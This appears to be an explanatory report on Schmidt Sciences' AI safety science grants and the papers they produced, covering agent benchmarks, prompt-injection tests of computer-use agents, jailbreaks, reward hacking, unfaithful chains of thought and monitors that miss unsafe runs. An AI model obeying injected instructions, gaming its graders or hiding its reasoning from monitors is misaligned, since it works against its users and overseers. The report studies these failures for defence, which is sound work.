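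The funded project is more modest. According to Schmidt Sciences' profile of Yoshua Bengio, it would develop quantitative guardrails that reduce risk as well as detect dangerous capabilities. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder. The guardrail estimates a 97% chance that another copy exists and a 3% chance that this is the only one. If its limit for serious harm is 1%, it blocks the deletion, even though the deletion is probably harmless. This depends on accurate estimates, because a guardrail that put the danger at 0.5% would have allowed the deletion. Developers can already get rough estimates from a language model. The long-term part of Bengio's agenda is to guarantee that such estimates are reliable.

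The Carnegie Mellon project on dynamic games, in which players move repeatedly and each move changes the situation, draws on game theory and control theory. Schmidt Sciences' profile of Andrea Bajcsy, one of the investigators, describes a new way to evaluate the safety of AI systems using adversarial games with several players. In the standard theory, a situation is safe if the system has at least one move after which the next situation is also safe, whatever its opponents do. Researchers can work backwards from outright failures to find every situation from which the opponents can force one.

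This catches failures that a test of single answers would miss. A customer-service agent might refuse to give out an address but reveal the street in one reply and the house number in another. However, the exact calculation is possible only for small games. A conversation can go in too many directions, so researchers have to approximate the opponents' best strategy, for instance by training another model to attack. That model may not be the strongest possible attacker, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

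Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was to work on conformal prediction, the method behind the looser guarantees mentioned earlier. Suppose a developer scores how badly a model did on each of 99 past cases with known answers. If a new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest score, which the developer can use as a cutoff.

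With a classifier, the user can apply the cutoff to every possible label and keep those that pass. This is difficult with language models, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile of Sharon Li, because they write their answers piece by piece and have an enormous range of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 words, too many to check. Li aimed to develop a new framework that gives formal confidence guarantees despite this difficulty.

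These three projects make up 11% of the titles. A fourth, by Sanjeev Arora of Princeton, also relies heavily on theory and would raise the share to 15%. Red-teaming gives a lower bound on risk, because a model can do at least the dangerous things testers have already made it do. Schmidt Sciences' profile of Arora describes a framework for measuring an upper bound, based on theories of how skills emerge in language models and what models know about their own skills. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four skills out of 1,000. Testers can't try them all, including when they test for catastrophic capabilities, so they need a theory that predicts results for the untested combinations from the tested ones.

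All four projects could produce something to try on existing models during the grant, so none looks like fully long-horizon theoretical work.

### Access from a company under study

OpenAI offered access through its API, which lets researchers' software send prompts to the company's models and receive the answers. Without this access, academics would have to pay for their tests or study weaker models that are free to download. Those charges could be large for Narayanan's project, whose title refers to "five nines" of reliability, an engineering term for 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000 tasks. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that takes about 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure. If each task cost $1 in API charges, the total would be $300,000, about four-fifths of an average grant. Schmidt Sciences did not say how much access grantees would get or whether they would have to pay for any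 of it.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, Kolter would study why attacks developed for one AI model also succeed against others. Kolter's research published in 2023 had found ways around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The team can use an API to test whether an attack carries over to one of OpenAI's models, but not to look inside the model. To learn why an attack carries over, the team has to compare the internal workings of several models, which outsiders can do only with models that anyone may download. The computing from the Center for AI Safety is more useful for that work than the API, and it does not depend on OpenAI's consent.

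The arrangement gives OpenAI some power over the research even if the company never tries to use it. OpenAI can retire a model halfway through a project, after which nobody can repeat the experiments. It can suspend accounts that send harmful requests, and research on attacks requires sending them. Grantees who want to keep their access have a reason to be careful about how they present embarrassing results. Easy access to one company's current products also encourages researchers to study them, and their findings may soon be out of date.

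Some of the people involved also have ties to AI companies. Kolter helps govern a company whose models the project might show to be vulnerable. A later copy of the program page, from Granted AI, lists a member of OpenAI's technical staff on the advisory board. People who work at AI companies know which problems matter in practice, but they also have an interest in which ones get attention. Still, the choice of projects does not look timid, since several attack or stress-test the kind of model OpenAI sells.

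Schmidt Sciences paid for the 27 projects itself, so grantees depended less on the AI companies than they would have if the companies had also funded the research. The companies do fund research through the AI Safety Fund, which their own association has managed since 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. By its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences was also offering its own computing, help from software engineers and API credits with more than one company, according to Granted AI, so grantees no longer had to rely on a single supplier. Google DeepMind and Google.org did, however, join Schmidt Sciences in funding a separate call for research on groups of agents, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

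## 2025 and 2026: what the first projects found

The first grantees began publishing papers within weeks of the announcement. Four papers that credit Schmidt Sciences are all about testing agents, so they show little about how the cohort's more theoretical projects have fared. But researchers have since run newer models on several of the same tests, which allows an early check on the program's aim of producing durable research.

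The times here run from February 11, 2025, when Schmidt Sciences announced the awards, to each paper's first public version. They are only a rough guide to speed, because a team may have started work before its grant arrived. All four papers also list other funders, so the program deserves only part of the credit.

### Cyberattacks and a faulty grader

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois published first, in March 2025. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can break into real web applications, whereas most earlier tests had used artificial puzzles or short pieces of code. The paper's acknowledgements name the "Schmidt Sciences Foundation", and Kang, quoted by Adams in the university's award notice, described the funded project as related to benchmarks of this kind.

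The team chose 40 vulnerabilities rated critical on a standard severity scale, all made public during six weeks of 2024. They rebuilt each vulnerable application in a sandbox and proved that an attacker could exploit it, which took 5 to 24 hours of skilled work per vulnerability. An agent succeeded if it caused any of eight kinds of damage, which software detected. The agent received the vulnerability's short description from a public database in the easier setting and no information about it in the harder one.

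Using GPT-4o and given five attempts per task, the best agents succeeded on up to 13% of the applications in the harder setting and 25% in the easier one. However, the paper's introduction gives 13% for the easier setting, and *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on cybersecurity agents, lists the original results as 10% and 12.5%.

*CyberEvolver* also lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on the original version of CVE-Bench. In 11 months, the benchmark had gone from a test that agents mostly failed to one with little room left to measure further progress. Some of the gain may come from contamination, since the vulnerabilities were public in 2024 and newer models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

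An audit of agent benchmarks also makes the 90% hard to interpret. Kang's group and researchers from several other institutions published it in July 2025, five months after the award, and it covered the group's own CVE-Bench. In the paper, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) thank Open Philanthropy and do not mention Schmidt Sciences, so it is better evidence about CVE-Bench than about what the program paid for.

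The audit looked for tasks that an agent could complete without the ability the benchmark was meant to test, and for graders that accepted wrong results or rejected right ones. Either fault weakens construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. For example, τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk, and in 38% of its airline tasks the customer asks for something impossible and the correct response is to change nothing. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

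Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faulty tasks, seven had faulty grading, and all ten had shortcomings in how their makers reported results. The errors could raise or lower scores. On one software benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything. On another, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

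CVE-Bench also counted one type of attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in a log, whether or not the command had run. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. That is more than the highest score in the original paper, so they must have measured it in other runs. A second error had added 10 points. Version 2.0 of the benchmark included their corrections, but the 90% score is for version 1.0, and the score alone doesn't show how many of the successes were real.

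The checklist has stayed useful longer than the scores, because running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to catch bad tasks on any benchmark, whichever models people are testing. The sandbox has also remained useful, although the group had to repair its grader, and its vulnerabilities will need to be replaced with new ones as agents master them.

### Agents that obey strangers

Computer-use agents look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. They read web pages, messages and files written by strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) at Ohio State University measured how often such attacks succeed. Huan Sun and two other professors there received the $500,000 award. The paper appeared in May 2025, three months after the announcement, and credits a "Schmidt Sciences Safety Science award".

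Testing this on live websites is risky, because a hijacked agent could do real damage. Safer tests had usually left out either the websites or the user's own computer. The Ohio State team connected a virtual computer to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. They paired each of nine ordinary tasks with each of 24 possible attacker goals and wrote four versions of each pair, which gave 864 tests.

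Weak agents can look safe in such tests because they may get lost before they reach the malicious text. The team therefore began most tests on the page that contained the text. They also counted attempts to obey the attacker separately from successes, since an agent may try and fail.

GPT-4o tried to carry out the attacker's goal in 92% of the tests and succeeded in 66%. For the computer-use version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 64% and 43%. Attacks on OpenAI's Operator succeeded least often, in 8% of tests, largely because it stops to ask the user about risky steps. When the team simulated an inattentive user who always agreed, the rate rose to 31%. A company that runs an agent unattended would lose most of that protection.

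An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates the risk of a single task. An agent with a 20% chance of falling for an attack in each independent run would score 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

In later versions of the paper, the team tested newer models on 50 of the tasks, this time starting from the beginning. The table shows the number of each outcome for the computer-use versions of five Claude models.

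| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Agent got lost or failed to finish | Agent detected the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 25 |

Up to Opus 4.5, the models became better at using a computer but not much better at noticing attacks, and the attack success rate rose to 83%. Opus 4.6 detected half of the attacks and fell for the other half. Attacks succeeded at the same rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for a very different reason, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

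With 50 tests, the 95% margin of error around a rate of 50% is about 14 percentage points, so the drop from 83% to 50% is probably real, but the difference between the first two models could easily be chance. The team picked these 50 tasks because they had worked best against earlier agents, so they are useful for comparing models but would overstate the danger of an average task. Since all the tests share one general style of attack, a developer could train a model to recognize that style and still leave it vulnerable to others.

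The team tried four more defenses, and none gave adequate protection. The best detector caught only 30% of the attacks on the same 50 tasks.

The original rates were out of date within a year, and the later ones will also become outdated. The team's distinction between an agent that lacks ability and one that resists attack has lasted longer. Without it, a buyer in 2025 might have mistaken an incapable agent for a safe one.

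### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also do damage while helping a user who means no harm. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues studied this at Carnegie Mellon in *OpenAgentSafety*, a paper from the project of the same name. It came out in July 2025, five months after the award, and is the only one of the four papers to credit the AI Safety Science program by its full name.

The researchers wrote 80 office tasks by hand, used GPT-4o to produce variations, and checked every result themselves, which gave them 356 tasks. Each agent worked in a sandbox with a real web browser, file system and programming tools, and could exchange messages with simulated colleagues and customers. In some tasks the user had bad intentions. In others the user meant no harm, but a simulated colleague tried to manipulate the agent, or the easiest way to do the job was unsafe. In one task with an innocent user, GPT-4o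 wrote a secret access key directly into shared code.

After each run, a script checked the files and websites for actual damage, and a second language model, GPT-4.1, reviewed the agent's actions for unsafe attempts as well. By GPT-4.1's grading, the rate of unsafe behavior ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

These percentages leave out tasks in which the agent failed before it encountered any danger. That happened in about 40% of Claude Sonnet 4's tasks, so roughly 30% of all its runs were unsafe (0.60 × 0.49). For o3-mini, the share was 41%. The team expects early failures to become rarer as models improve, which would expose agents to danger more often. The first four Claude models in the Ohio State tests show that pattern.

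The two graders also rank the models differently. o3-mini was the least safe of the seven models according to GPT-4.1 but the safest according to the scripts, which recorded damage in 32% of its tasks that reached a dangerous point, compared with 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52% for GPT-5. This is probably because the scripts count only harm that an agent completes, and the more capable agents complete more of what they start. A company choosing a model would have to decide whether it cares more about what an agent attempts or about the damage it does today.

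Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved unsafely in about 30% of the tasks where the user openly asked for something harmful, but in 86% of those where nobody meant any harm. Its developer had evidently trained it to refuse suspicious requests, which helped little when a request looked normal.

The most widely useful result may be about the grader, GPT-4.1. Two experts reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs and agreed 94% of the time. They judged 72% of the runs unsafe, while GPT-4.1 flagged only 36%. Even if every flag was correct, GPT-4.1 caught no more than half of the unsafe runs. The published rates are therefore probably too low, at least for GPT-4o.

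GPT-4.1's grading mistakes matter for the program's 2024 hope of automating tests. A researcher can correct for them if the error rates are known and stable, but the experts checked only one model's runs. GPT-4.1 often missed cases in which an agent carried out an unsafe request without stating that it would. If another model describes its actions more explicitly, GPT-4.1 might catch a larger share of its unsafe runs, making the comparison between the two models unfair.

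The rates for these seven models are dated, and a better grader would change them even if the models stayed the same. Other researchers can still reuse the sandbox and add tasks to it. Combining scripts with a language model remains sensible as long as each catches cases the other misses. But the tasks are invented, and the team did not compare the results with accidents in real offices, so it is still unknown how well the benchmark's scores predict behavior in actual use.

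### The same task, five times

Most agent tests measure how often an agent succeeds, but not whether it will succeed at the same task tomorrow. Arvind Narayanan's group at Princeton studied this problem in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The first version appeared in February 2026, a year after the award. The group thanks Schmidt Sciences without naming the program, but Schmidt Sciences lists a project on the same subject, "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents," among the program's first projects.

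The Princeton team looked at how engineers define reliability in aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and derived 12 measures in four groups. *Consistency* is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. *Robustness* is whether it copes with a reworded request or a broken tool. *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results. *Safety*, in this narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

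Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. Imagine two agents that both succeed 70% of the time. The first always completes seven tasks out of ten and always fails the other three, so p is 1 or 0 for every task and it scores 1. The second has a 70% chance on every task and scores 0.4², or 0.16. An ordinary benchmark would rank them equally, but a manager could assign the first agent the seven tasks it can do and give the rest to a person. The second agent has only a 17% chance of completing any given task five times in a row.

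The team ran each task five times, which is enough to compare agents but gives only a rough estimate of p. An agent with an equal chance of succeeding or failing on each run would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because its success rate over five runs would differ from one half.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24 airline tasks, and removing those tasks raised accuracy substantially. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, covering about two years of releases.

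Accuracy rose much faster than reliability in that time. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents handled broken tools well but had trouble when the team reworded a request without changing its meaning.

However, progress was uneven, and the overall result depends on which measures are averaged. Recent models were noticeably better at estimating their own chances of success and broke fewer rules. The overall score is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide rare disasters. Someone who cared mainly about rule-breaking would therefore see more improvement than the overall score shows.

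The results are also limited because two benchmarks are a small sample of what agents do, the team used only one software setup for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The method needed a correction after readers found a mistake in how an earlier version described the consistency calculation.

Of the four results, this is the only one that newer models haven't overturned. The published version includes models from 2026, which still show the gap between accuracy and reliability. The gap could close if developers began to train for consistency, and the same 12 measures would show the change. The individual scores will become outdated, but it will still make sense to test any agent whose behavior varies by running a task several times under slightly different conditions.

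### What five nines would take

The Princeton project's title sets a standard of no more than one failure in 100,000 tasks, which is much higher than its experiments could test. The 3/n rule, which follows from a short calculation, gives the number of trials without a failure needed to prove that standard is met.

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance drops to 5%, a tester who has seen no failures can reject p, and every higher rate, with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

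n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For p = 1/100,000, the answer is 299,572 trials.

All of those trials have to finish without a failure. With one failure, the tester would need about 474,000 trials to support the same claim, and with two, about 630,000. A good agent may fail the test through bad luck. An agent that fails once in 200,000 tasks is twice as reliable as the standard requires, but it has a 22% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without a failure. An agent ten times as reliable as the standard requires would still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

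By comparison, the Princeton team's five runs of 165 GAIA tasks come to 825 trials. Even a perfect record would show only that the failure rate was below about 0.36%, a reliability of between two and three nines. That bound is optimistic, because five runs of the same task are not independent evidence about other tasks.

More computing can't easily make up the difference. If each task takes an agent ten minutes, 300,000 tasks take 50,000 hours, or three weeks with 100 copies running day and night. Testing must start over when the developer updates the model. Anyone who wants to make claims about very rare failures therefore needs better statistical theory to avoid running hundreds of thousands of trials each time.

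Testers can reduce the number of trials by looking where failures are likely. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains an awkward fraction, and a model gets 1% of those requests wrong but never fails on others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester would need about a million randomly chosen requests to see ten failures, but only about 1,000 requests that contain the awkward fraction. Dividing the failure rate on those requests by 1,000, to account for their rarity, gives the same overall rate.

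Statisticians call this importance sampling. A tester draws each input with a chosen probability Q instead of its normal probability P, then multiplies each failure by P/Q so that the average still estimates the normal failure rate. The hard part is finding which inputs cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn this during the test. Zico Kolter co-wrote the paper, but it lists Bosch and a US standards agency as its funders, so it is not a result of the program.

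They took nine school mathematics problems and changed the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Their software started by sampling evenly, recorded which names and numbers appeared in the failures, and shifted the next round of sampling towards them. It kept drawing some inputs at random to avoid missing other weaknesses.

The method works because failures cluster. In the best case, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem involved the same number, and Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer trials than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. Most of the reductions were more than twofold, but on some problems there was almost none. The method helps most when failures are rare and concentrated, and least when they are scattered.

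It also revealed differences that a normal benchmark would miss. On one problem, two models that both scored above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. In a service that handles a million such questions a day, the first model would make 254 errors a day and the second 614, while 99.999% reliability would allow only ten.

Kim and colleagues tested small models and took the majority answer from several attempts. Their questions had known answers and a few parts that software could vary. An agent booking travel or editing files faces situations that nobody can list in advance. A method that needs few trials will still give too low an estimate if the agent's worst failures occur in situations the tester never samples. Extending the method to agents would require more theory and a good description of the situations they face.

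### What aged and what lasted

Another paper, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), has a looser link to the program, in that its subject matches the project Carnegie Mellon University announced for Kolter. Eight months after the award, it reported that measurements of a model's internal activity help predict when an attack will transfer, but it tested only four small, older models.

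The other papers partly support the program's claim to durability. Specific scores lost most of their value within about a year, as Schmidt Sciences had expected in 2024. Methods lasted longer, although two of them needed corrections, and even the oldest has been public for less than two years as of December 2026. Publication was probably quick largely because work was already under way, especially on CVE-Bench, which had taken hundreds of hours to build and came out only a month after the award. These projects are near-term empirical work, and what has survived from them is mostly good experimental practice, with no theorems that would hold for any future system.

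| Paper | Time from award to first version | What has aged | What has lasted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, CVE-Bench | 1 month | Success rates of 13% to 25%; the original grader; increasingly, the 40 tasks | The sandbox, with proof that each task is possible |
| Liao and colleagues, RedTeamCUA | 3 months | Attack success rates for every model tested | Separating resistance to attack from lack of ability |
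| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, OpenAgentSafety | 5 months | Unsafe rates for seven models | The extendable sandbox; checking a language-model grader against scripts and people |
| Zhu and colleagues, benchmark checklist (credits Open Philanthropy, not Schmidt Sciences) | 5 months | Error estimates for benchmarks that their makers have since repaired | The checklist, including the do-nothing agent |
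| Rabanser and colleagues, agent reliability | 12 months | Scores and rankings of 15 models | The 12 measures; the gap between accuracy and reliability, through models from 2026 |

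## March 2025: short projects on reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the model that made step-by-step reasoning a standard feature, in September 2024, the same month as the program's draft agenda. By early 2025, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic had reasoning models too. On March 13, 2025, a month after announcing its first grants, Schmidt Sciences launched a second call for proposals, only about reasoning models. An announcement for AI safety researchers, *Schmidt Sciences Technical AI Safety RFP on Inference-Time Compute* (Gajarawala, 2025), called the new approach "poorly understood".

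### Computation while answering

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each word it writes. If it must give the product of 47 and 86 immediately, it can do very little calculation. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and that 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add the two to get 4,042. These steps are the model's chain of thought.

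Earlier models could also write out their steps when asked, but developers train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to check its steps and try another approach when one fails. Developers can also use the extra computation for repeated attempts. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority answer from 11 independent attempts is right about 75% of the time.

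Safety researchers had reasons for both worry and hope. Test scores now depended on how long a model could reason, so a refusal rate measured with short reasoning might not hold with longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit mistakes in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. But people can read a chain of thought, and if a model writes down a harmful plan, a second model can detect and stop it. This works only if the text reflects how the model reaches its answer, which rewarding correct answers does nothing to ensure.

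### A call for quick results

Schmidt Sciences asked applicants to name the most critical technical safety problem or opportunity that inference-time compute had created and explain how they would tackle it. It offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months and wanted "swiftly conducted" research with concrete products, such as tools or models. Initial submissions were limited to 500 words and due on April 30. Schmidt Sciences planned to invite some applicants to submit full proposals in May and expected research to begin in the third quarter of 2025.

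Short applications take newcomers little time, and the call encouraged teams from outside North America and Western Europe, but the other terms favored established experimental groups. Reviewers considered applicants' track records, and teams could use the full proposal to show that they already had the people and infrastructure to start quickly. A professor who first had to hire a postdoc could lose a third of a 12-month project. Theorists could apply, since Schmidt Sciences listed theoretical analyses among the results it wanted, but they needed a question they could expect to settle within 18 months.

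The 2024 agenda had postponed new methods for making models safer, but the second call asked for them as well as tests. It excluded policy research and most research on human testers. It also excluded "broad alignment theory", catastrophic risk and conventional formal verification unless they related to inference-time compute. A proof about the limits of long reasoning would therefore have been eligible, but not a general theory of how to give an AI system the right goals, which is the kind of work most likely to take decades.

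Schmidt Sciences still wanted insights that would apply to many models, in keeping with its aim of durability. But it tied the call to one way of building AI systems, and so accepted a limit on how long the results could last. A finding about readable reasoning could hold for every reasoning model of 2025 and still become irrelevant if developers found a way to do without written reasoning.

### Twenty projects

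Schmidt Sciences listed 19 projects from this call in June 2026 and had added a twentieth by September. It did not name the investigators or give the amounts. The table groups the projects by title, as with the first cohort.

| Main subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Making models behave more safely | 9 | Preventing reward hacking; test-time unlearning; safe reasoning in robots |
| Faithful, readable or monitorable reasoning | 5 | Measuring faithfulness by running code; whether monitoring improves safety |
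| Risks and tendencies of reasoning models | 5 | Motivated reasoning; behavior under observation; goal-directed agents |
| Limits of the approach | 1 | Fundamental limitations of test-time compute |

Two of the projects on readable reasoning also aim to improve readability, so 11 of the 20 projects involve some kind of fix, compared with six of 27 in the first cohort. The program had moved towards research that developers could apply directly, which brings practical benefits sooner if the fixes work.

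Several of the fixes act while the model is answering. One project uses "Q-value guided decoding". In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the total future reward an agent can expect after a move. For text, the idea is to estimate how safe the finished answer is likely to be after each possible next step, and to steer the model towards the better steps. A developer could add this to an existing model without retraining it, but a bad estimate would steer the model towards worse steps.

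The project on "latent" chain-of-thought reasoning is the most forward-looking. A model that reasons latently passes along its intermediate results as lists of numbers instead of words, which could be more efficient but would make the reasoning unreadable to people. If developers adopted the technique widely, the other four projects on readable reasoning would have much less to study, so funding this one helped guard against that possibility.

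### How to measure faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they often introduce a cause themselves and check whether it appears in the chain of thought.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favors C. On 200 questions, the model switches to the option in the hint. In 60 of those 200 cases, the chain of thought mentions the hint as a reason, so the faithfulness score is 30%. The other 800 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected the answer.

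Models also change their answers by chance. If the researcher asks the questions a second time without any hint, the model might switch to those same options on 20 of them. The hint then caused only about 180 of the 200 switches. Assuming that the 60 mentions all belong to those 180, the corrected score is

60 / (200 − 20) = 33%

Researchers still have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. A model might write, "The professor says C, but let me check," and then reach C by an argument that doesn't hold up. One reader could count that as admitting the hint's influence, and another could count it as hiding it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), overall faithfulness was 69.7% when a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did the judging, and 82.6% when a combination of keyword matching and another language model did. The two methods differed most on hints that appealed to the user's opinion, by 43 percentage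 points. They agreed on which models ranked higher, so the test is more useful for comparing models than for deciding how far to trust any one of them.

Planted hints are also easy for a model to leave out of its chain of thought, because following a hint takes almost no work and the model can do it without writing anything down. A complicated task may force the model to write out its steps because it can't hold them all internally. A model that doesn't mention hints could therefore still reveal a long harmful plan in its chain of thought.

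For this reason many researchers now study monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing or about to do. One common score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe cases the monitor catches and the share of safe cases it clears. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe. A monitor that clears everything is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. A monitor that catches 40 of the unsafe answers and clears 855 of the 950 safe ones has a balanced accuracy of 85%, even though 95 of its 135 alarms are false.

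At least two of the funded projects could improve these measurements. According to Stanford's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*, Syrgkanis and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon will try to make chains of thought reflect how models actually reached their answers. The project on code execution could provide a firmer check than a judge's opinion. If a model writes that a variable equals 7 at a certain line, a researcher can verify this by running the program. That shows whether the stated reasoning is correct, though the model may not have used it.

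### Which instruction comes first

The best-documented result so far comes from Ohio State University. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) credits Schmidt Sciences, and its title closely matches one of the 20 projects. The paper appeared in November 2025, eight months after the call opened and a few months after the earliest planned start.

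A company that sets up a chatbot gives it standing instructions, called the system prompt, which should take priority over users' requests. Models often obey the user anyway. Zheng and colleagues tried to teach them to think about which instruction takes priority before they answer.

They began with existing exercises in which a simple program can check whether the model followed a rule. In one exercise, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections and the user asks for a plan for a cheap, healthy meal. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the users' requests to conflict with the rule, here by asking for no special formatting. This produced 7,192 training examples. During reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about the two instructions before answering. The program then rewarded answers that followed the system prompt. Because no language model graded the answers, the model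 could not learn to exploit a grader's misjudgments, a problem that had worried Schmidt Sciences in 2024. The program could still reward an answer that followed the rule but was otherwise poor.

The table gives scores on a separate test for cases where instructions conflict. Both models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the one on the right is newer and larger.

| Setup | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
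|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.1% | 42.9% |
| Reasoning | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| Reasoning, plus a prompt to consider which instruction has priority | 46.5% | 91.0% |
| The same, after training | 63.5% | 92.5% |

Training raised the older model's score 17 points above the best result from prompting. Rewarding answers at random produced no gain, so the improvement depended on which answers were rewarded. A version trained without reasoning scored only 45.3%, which suggests that the reasoning helped too. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. Using more inference-time compute to make the trained model reason for longer brought no significant improvement.

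Training added only 1.5 points for the newer model, because a plain request to consider priorities had already raised its score to 91%. The fix had aged, as the first cohort's benchmarks did, because developers had solved most of this particular problem by other means within about a year.

The method did more for the newer model on safety tests, although none of the training examples concerned safety. Zheng and colleagues added a system prompt that prohibited harmful answers, then tried to get around it with jailbreaks, requests written to trick a model into breaking its rules. With both prompts in place, training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 64% to 41% on the older model and from 38% to 24% on the newer one. The success rate of a set of prompt injections fell from 49% to 33% on the older model and from 12% to 7% on the newer one.

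However, on Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, the injections' success rate rose from 40% to 58% after training. The model had failed to help with most legitimate requests in the same test before training, but helped with 72% of them afterwards. Zheng and colleagues attribute the rise in successful injections to this trade-off. They tested only models small enough for a university to train, with up to 35 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would add to the largest commercial models.

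### Forgetting the answer but not the reasoning

Schmidt Sciences also funds a project on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, according to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. Sijia Liu of Michigan State University leads the project, with Atlas Wang at UT Austin and Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois.

Liu's group published the groundwork, *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025, before the planned start of the grants. The paper acknowledges other funders, including Open Philanthropy, so it shows the line of research Schmidt Sciences chose to fund and is not a result of the grant.

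They began with a standard method that works on a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. The method retrains the model so that hazardous text produces activity close to a fixed random pattern, while other text produces the same activity as before. In symbols, training minimizes

E‖M(x) − c·u‖² + γ E‖M(y) − M₀(y)‖²

Here x is text to forget and y is text to keep. M is the activity of the model in training, and M₀ is that of the original model. The random pattern is u, the number c sets its size, and γ sets the weight given to preserving everything else. E means the average over many texts.

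On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, this lowered the accuracy of a small reasoning model based on Meta's Llama from 62% to 31%, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. But OpenAI's o3-mini classified 19.7% of the model's chains of thought as still containing relevant knowledge, ruling out wrong options or pointing to the right one. Anyone who could read the reasoning could therefore recover some of the knowledge meant to be removed. Telling the model to skip its reasoning hardly helped.

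Wang and colleagues therefore applied the same scrambling to the model's reasoning about the hazardous text. This cut the leaks to 1.0% but also destroyed the model's ability to reason, and its score on a standard mathematics test fell from 86% to zero. When they added a third term to preserve the model's activity during mathematical reasoning, the score recovered to 84% and the leaks stayed at 1.0%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge still fell from 53% to 46%, about the same as with the standard method.

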